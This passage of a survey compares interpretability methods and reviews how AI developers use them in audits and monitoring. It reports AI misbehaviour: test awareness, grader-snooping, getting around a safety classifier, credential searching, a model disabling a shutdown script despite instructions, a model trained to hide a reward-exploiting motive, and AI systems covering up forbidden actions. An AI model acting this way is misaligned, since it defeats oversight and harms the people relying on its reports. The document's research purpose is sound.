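A method that needs no SAE pointed the same way. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the differences between two models:

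amplified logits = final model's logits + α × (final model's logits − earlier model's logits)

If a token's logit rose from 2 to 3 during training, setting α to 1 raises it to 4. With this amplification, the model mentioned being tested more often and earlier in its answers. The method can only reveal differences in what a model writes, whereas the SAE comparison also covered how the model represented the prompts.

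The researchers then tested whether the representations affected behaviour. On 100 invented scenarios, the unmodified model never took the harmful action, and more than 80% of the time it mentioned being tested. Steering against directions related to evaluation awareness reduced these mentions. Steering against some of them also raised the rate of harmful actions, to at most 8–9%. Steering against ten random SAE features produced no harmful actions, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The effect varied between tests, and the rate stayed at zero on one about financial crime.

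Ten of the directions came from SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In longer audits, the direction from this pair and the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content both increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The SAE helped the researchers identify what to test, but once they had the idea, two sentences were enough to build a useful direction. This fits the argument of Peng and colleagues.

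The search found no increase in features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic warns that this does not rule out deception. The dictionary might lack the relevant feature, or the feature might have changed too little to rank highly.

### Flagging transcripts from training

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features to search transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. An automated system built pairs of contrasting examples to find features for chosen concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. Researchers added other features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

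The researchers recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if any feature's value was in the top 1% of a reference set. If they monitored 50 independent features, this rule would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

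The system found behaviour that researchers wanted to know about. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security were active while the model found an unapproved way to run commands.

However, researchers knew most of the concepts in advance. They did not know which transcripts contained them, but they could have used a set of probes to search for the same concepts. The system card does not compare the SAE with probes, so this success does not show that the task needed an SAE. The features that researchers added after seeing them in transcripts are better examples of discovery.

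Feature labels could also be misread. After a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned to let the user add it instead. Features labelled as secrecy and policy violations were active, which suggests deliberate evasion. But a second method translated the model's activations into text, which described the workaround as legitimate in the model's view. The features may have represented getting around a check without representing it as wrong.

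Anthropic used similar monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this distinction had so far had modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Autoencoders that write text

The method that produced text in the Mythos audit is part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how to train one:

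1. The model under study processes a large body of text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a token's vector and writes a description of it.
3. A second copy, shortened to end at the same layer, reads only this description and produces a vector. This copy is the reconstructor.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

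The reconstructor can learn from this error directly, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement because it outputs separate words rather than numbers that could change slightly. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that lead to smaller errors more likely.

Suppose the model being trained describes the activation at "Dallas" as "a place name" (reconstruction error 0.5), "a city in Texas" (0.3) and "a sports team" (0.7). The average error is 0.5, so training makes "a city in Texas" more likely and "a sports team" less likely.

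Reconstruction error can be low even if the text is unreadable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting style. After training on the summaries alone, the NLA explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

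The two copies could still have developed a hidden code in which ordinary words carried unrelated information. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

An NLA can describe a combination of ideas even when an SAE has no single feature for it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and in one case replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne".

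The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They then found such examples in the data. This counts as discovery because it is hard to see what labelled examples anyone could have prepared beforehand.

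### Invented details and long explanations

NLA descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a prompt for a poem quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another description, of a text about Korean history, named a historical source that the text did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly constant during training, so longer training may not remove them.

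Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were correct more often than statements about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Both findings are about claims describing the text the model had read, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model believes or intends may be wrong in the same way, but are much harder to verify.

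The verbaliser is a whole language model, so it can add its own inferences. If a description mentions deception, the audited model may have represented deception, or the verbaliser may have inferred it from other information. An SAE feature can also have a misleading label, but its strength comes from a fixed calculation on the activation.

NLAs also require a lot of computing. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, which is about $1,700 at $3 an hour. The verbaliser is as large as the model it describes and writes around 500 tokens per description, so describing one activation takes roughly 500 times as much computing as the model needs to process one token. The SAE in the earlier estimate added about 7%. Describing an activation for every token in a 2,000-token transcript would produce about a million tokens of explanation.

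Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens to examine. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by picking 50 random tokens from each transcript and counting the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

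Sampling can also miss evidence. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed in its answers, apparently because few of the 50 sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

### A model with a hidden motive

Auditing games test discovery methods on a model with a hidden property that the organisers know but the auditor does not. For one game, Marks and other Anthropic researchers (2025) trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training.

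The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which described 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide its reasons. To win, an auditor has to find the motive that connects the odd behaviours, not just notice one of them.

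In earlier experiments with AI agents as auditors, Bricken and other Anthropic researchers found that an SAE helped when its training data included the documents about the invented study, but not when those documents were left out. The SAE that helped may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data. That is a serious weakness for discovery, because a real auditor may not have the relevant data or know that it exists.

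Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an NLA and an SAE trained only on general text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also talk to the model. Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, the auditor found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with the NLA and in less than 3% with other tools.

The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. An SAE can help find an unknown concept only if its dictionary contains that concept, which is unlikely if the concept was rare or missing in the SAE's training data.

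The NLA had an advantage here because it started as a copy of the audited model. Its weights already held information about the invented study, even though its own training text did not mention it. Any auditor with access to a model's weights could also start from a copy, so the comparison is a fair test of usefulness. But the stored information might lead the NLA to mention the study when an activation contains only a hint of it. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what information the model has stored than about what it was using at a particular token.

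The success rate may also overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model biases. Explanations from NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though the same rules applied to auditors with SAEs.

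Even with these advantages, at least 85% of attempts failed. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 72–80% chance of at least one correct report, compared with at most 26% for the other tools. The auditor would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

The easiest approach was to search the right data. When auditors could search only the text from the first stage of training, they often looked for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and NLAs gave no benefit. When auditors could also search the data from later stages, they spent most of their effort on that data and did worse.

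### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it with supervised learning on activations paired with questions whose answers are already known. This makes it more direct than an NLA for checking a particular suspicion.

The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represented the user as Russian, an oracle may answer yes because that is plausible. An NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. They used a single narrow dataset, which probably made this problem worse.

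The Jacobian lens works without a second language model. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's chance of producing each word later, averaged over many texts. Researchers can use this to list the words that an activation makes the model most likely to produce later. On the Dallas prompt, a successful reading would include "Texas", even though the model never outputs it.

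Some positions in the text give very noisy estimates, which distort the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved version that groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and gives little weight to groups that work poorly. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

| Method | What it learns from | What the researcher receives | Main weakness for discovery |
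|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled activations | A list of features and their strengths | Misses concepts that are not in its dictionary |
| Natural language autoencoder | Unlabelled activations, after a start on written summaries | A description of each activation | Invents details and costs a lot to run |
| Activation oracle | Activations with questions and known answers | An answer to a chosen question | The question may prompt a plausible guess |
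| Jacobian lens | Averaged effects of activations on later words | A list of words | Can't name an idea that has no word of its own |

### From a suspicious finding to a circuit

If a feature for deception is active while a model gives a false answer, the model may have planned to deceive, or it may have represented the answer as false only after producing it. Circuit analysis can help researchers distinguish between such explanations, and it is practical at this stage because they have only a few prompts to examine.

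In one such case, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer.

The team then built an attribution graph, which showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the problem. The tool's output also influenced the model's answer, but less than this earlier result did. The graph supports the explanation that the model relied on its own calculation and detected the conflict late.

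Researchers also followed up suspicious features by steering. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Steering against the feature made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Steering towards it also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that the action is bad, so strengthening it can trigger a refusal.

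Tracing such behaviour to its origin in training was harder. The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and the researchers could not clearly link changes in behaviour to changes in feature strength. In some cases, they had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the transcripts.

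## How widely each method is used in 2026

When Arora and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning "a dominant approach" in early 2026, they could have meant several things. "Dominant" has at least four meanings in this field:

- *Most studied*: more researchers work on the method, or publish about it, than on any other.
- *Best supported by open tools*: outsiders can find more ready-made software, trained components and websites for it.
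- *Most used in audits*: AI developers rely on it when they examine their leading models for unwanted behaviour.
- *Most used in deployed monitoring*: companies run it on live traffic to catch misuse or errors.

Which method is most widely used can depend on whether we count research papers or use in products. For example, researchers might write hundreds of papers about SAEs while companies monitor their chatbots with probes.

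### Why SAEs spread after 2023

Because SAE training needs no labels, one team can publish a dictionary and others can search it for whatever interests them. Sharing dictionaries also saves a lot of money. Few university groups could store the data used to train the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, but many can download one of them.

Websites have made sparse autoencoder results easy to browse. On Neuronpedia, a visitor can type a sentence and see which features are active without writing any code. But Smith and colleagues point out that the features that appear for an arbitrary sentence often don't match any clear explanation.

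Early results also mattered because they showed that dictionary learning worked on commercial models, not only on toy models. These results included the 2024 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and the circuits that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025.

The hope of a general solution was probably the main reason researchers turned to SAEs. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had taken up SAEs as a possible way to make any activation readable, which would have made many other problems in the field much easier. Researchers could also show progress quickly by designing SAEs with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The team now thinks this measure was misleading. Nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what an SAE with a lower error could do that an older one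 couldn't. In the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study, the team learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

SAEs now share some of these advantages with other methods. Neurons can be used without labels or a dictionary, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They also found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

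### Papers and researchers

Papers on mechanistic interpretability are hard to count. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that searching for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" misses relevant papers that don't use it and finds papers about mechanistic explanations in other sciences. The survey's search on Web of Science, a database of academic publications, returned only 24 papers, which were relevant but plainly a small part of the literature. Many researchers also now count probing as mechanistic, although it has a different origin, so a rising count could reflect a change in what the phrase covers.

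*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) searched the SAE literature up to 12 October 2026 and found 194 separate candidates, mostly from 2024 to 2026. The survey included 138 of them after checking their scope and sources. This confirms that the SAE literature is large and still growing, but the survey did not count papers on probes, attention heads or circuits in the same way.

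A better comparison comes from Shallow Review, an annual overview of research on AI safety. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* sorts work from 2025 into 14 areas, and a companion table estimates how many people work full-time on each. "Sparse coding" is its name for SAEs and related methods. The six areas closest to the methods compared here are:

| Area | Papers | Estimated full-time researchers |
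|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering, including circuits | 33 | 100–200 |
| Activation engineering, including steering | 15 | 20–100 |
| Monitoring concepts | 11 | 50–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 | 10–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 | 20–40 |

Sparse coding has the most papers, but only 44 of the 202 entries (22%) across all 14 areas. Reverse engineering has more researchers. The staff estimates are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each area and are not specialists in most of them.

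Sparse coding's lead in papers also depends on how the reviewers drew the boundaries between areas. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* area includes *Circuit Tracing* and two papers on scaling up the search for circuits of SAE features, which could all count as reverse engineering. Moving six papers from sparse coding to reverse engineering would put reverse engineering ahead, 39 to 38.

The list has no separate area for probes. Papers about them most likely fall under monitoring concepts, lie detectors and latent knowledge, which together have 31 entries. Some lie detectors use only a model's output, so these areas probably contain fewer than 31 probe papers. But this kind of count misses much of the use of probes, because a researcher who trains a probe to check one step of a study on another subject will not describe the result as a paper about probes. The list also covers only AI safety,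 whereas linguists and other researchers outside that field have used probes for a decade.

A high count also does not mean that researchers approve of the method, since they may study it partly because they disagree about whether it works. The 44 papers on sparse coding include some that report weaknesses. Kantamneni and colleagues found little benefit from SAE probes, Paulo and Belrose showed that the features depend on the random seed, and Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs do not find a model's basic units.

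### Open dictionaries and shared software

SAEs have by far the most visible public infrastructure of the four methods. Together, *Gemma Scope 2* and *Qwen-Scope* provide SAEs for every layer of a dozen open models. SAEBench provides a standard set of tests, and Neuronpedia has pages for individual features. *Gemma Scope 2* also includes transcoders, so it supports circuit analysis too.

This lead exists partly because researchers who want to use an SAE have to train one or find one already trained, whereas probes and attention analysis work without published components.

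Researchers are releasing newer methods through the same channels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code for NLAs and trained NLAs for popular open models. In October 2026, Anthropic released the code for its J++ lens, which doesn't need an SAE, and put an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia, the best-known website for browsing SAE features.

Public tools mostly help people who study open models. Outsiders cannot record the activations of Claude or Gemini, so for those models they depend on what the developers choose to report.

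### Audits of leading models

Anthropic has described its audits in the most detail. Its researchers used SAE features to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before or around their release. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, they trained the SAE for Mythos Preview on activations from about two-thirds of the way through a post-training snapshot of the model, and used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's behaviour. Anthropic can choose any method, so its repeated use of SAEs is good evidence that its auditors find them helpful.

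Anthropic's auditors also relied on other methods, such as NLAs and steering directions built from pairs of prompts.

In one Google DeepMind test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next problem. It could prevent the shutdown by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation.

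Applying interpretability methods to such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers first read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there and did not use SAEs, probes or circuit analysis.

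Google DeepMind also searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour. The team found some evidence that the model recognised tests, as well as apparent frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". Reading transcripts will become less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In the shutdown case, though, reading them was faster than any method that examines the model's internals, and the prompt change directly tested the explanation.

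### Monitoring in products

The best-documented monitors learn from labelled examples. Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for cyberattacks led to misuse probes in Gemini, and Anthropic researchers designed a classifier with a linear probe as its first stage. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* lists an earlier project on the same idea, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which saves computing by reusing activations the language model has already produced. These projects support a March 2025 prediction by Smith and colleagues that linear probes would have many practical uses as monitors that need little computing.

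Rakuten's detector for personal data is the main counterexample, but even it is a supervised probe that reads SAE features.

The published examples may not be typical, since companies have reasons to keep the details of their defences secret.

### Google DeepMind lowers the priority of SAE research

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give less priority to basic research on SAEs. Their SAE probes had detected harmful intent less well than linear probes. They wrote that this result was disheartening but did not by itself justify the change. Other teams had reported similarly disappointing results with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. SAEs had clearly beaten good baselines in only a few cases, mostly on narrow tasks with simple concepts, such as identifying whether a text is a regular expression.

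The team based its argument on repeated failures, because no single failure proved much when nobody knew which tasks would suit SAEs best. It argued that if SAEs were a great advance, researchers should have had less trouble finding tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. It also doubted that SAEs would ever recover a model's true concepts, was unsure whether such concepts exist, and suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

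In their announcement, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith and colleagues said they would still keep SAEs in their toolkit, and were especially hopeful about using them to explore mysterious failures. They wanted others to keep improving SAEs, but by studying why they fail on practical tasks rather than by making reconstruction slightly more accurate. They cited Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones and seem to reduce feature absorption, as an encouraging example. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute, and said they might return to the subject themselves.

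Later that year, the company released *Gemma Scope 2*, whose lead authors included Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, two of the researchers behind the March announcement. The team had made research on better SAEs a lower priority, but the company still put substantial resources into providing SAEs for others to use.

### The pragmatic programme

The December 2025 statement went further, replacing the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks with work on specific safety problems. The two main reasons it gave were that progress towards complete understanding had been disappointing and that models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. Most existing methods struggle with these cases, which involve large models, long written reasoning and the use of tools.

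Dictionary learning was one of several examples of limited progress. Its reconstruction error showed no sign of going away, and self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. The team now asks researchers to choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a future one. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompts, probes, steering and reading the model's reasoning, and developing more complex ones only when these fail.

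The team's main example is evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the best steering direction came from one pair of prompts despite the field's years of work on SAEs. This is a fair point about steering, but it is weaker evidence about discovery, for which Anthropic's researchers had used an SAE.

The DeepMind team accepts that SAEs are a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery. In one of its examples, a project on hallucination, researchers came across SAE features that seemed to respond to people and things the model knew about. Steering with these features could make the model invent answers or claim not to know simple facts. The team values this result mainly as evidence that SAEs can reveal something unexpected. But it advises researchers to build a dataset once they know what they want to study.

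Google DeepMind is still interested in SAE research that aims at practical results, such as better performance in auditing games, but no longer regards lower reconstruction error as a goal in itself. It describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not call for an end to it. It recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for researchers who already have trained transcoders.

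How far other researchers should follow the team depends partly on their goals. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly considers the possibility of very powerful AI within two to five years. It acknowledges that researchers who expect such AI much later will feel less urgency. A scientist who wants to understand neural networks for their own sake could accept all the team's evidence and still work on better dictionaries.

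### Anthropic turns to present-day safety

Anthropic had long been the laboratory most closely associated with full decomposition. Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team had historically aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey added that, over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of detail.

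The team wants to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, partly because it worries that people will learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have recently attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation influenced it. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

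Lindsey describes a change in the team's goals, and these reasons make tools for reading activations more necessary. The team could use probes, SAEs, NLAs or attribution graphs for this, and its publications from the same year suggest a mixture. In May, Anthropic reported on how to predict which transcoder features will steer a model. In June, a note on turn-averaged SAEs from Anthropic's programme for visiting researchers called SAEs "a valuable tool" and adapted them to long conversations, which investigators have to read. NLAs and the J++ lens were new methods that did not need an SAE.

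### Goodfire and OpenAI

Goodfire's research has changed direction more than once. The company published work on steering Llama 3 with SAEs in September 2024 and a map of the features of Llama 3.3 70B that December. By June 2025, it was also publishing on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. Its September 2026 guide advised against using SAEs for concepts known in advance. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers should study neurons directly instead of training SAEs to untangle them.

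There is less evidence about OpenAI's methods since its 2024 SAE for GPT-4. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This suggests that OpenAI's leadership is interested in alternatives to SAEs, but it is weak evidence about which methods the company's researchers use day to day.

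### Which method is dominant?

SAEs were probably the most common subject of interpretability papers in AI safety in 2025, but their lead over circuit research was so small that it could have depended on how reviewers sorted a few papers. More researchers probably worked on reverse engineering than on SAEs. There is too little evidence to rank the methods for 2026, or for interpretability research outside AI safety.

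SAEs almost certainly have the best open tools, judged by the availability of trained components, standard tests and browsable results. But probes are easier than SAEs to set up without such tools, so having better tools is only weak evidence that a newcomer should choose SAEs.

Anthropic regularly uses SAEs in audits, and the record is detailed enough to make this fairly certain. It also uses steering, NLAs and plain reading of transcripts. One company's practice can't show which method is most used across the industry, and Google DeepMind tends to use simpler methods in its published cases.

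Published evidence suggests that deployed monitoring systems use supervised probes, many of them nonlinear, more than SAEs. This conclusion warrants moderate confidence because it rests on a handful of systems that companies chose to describe.
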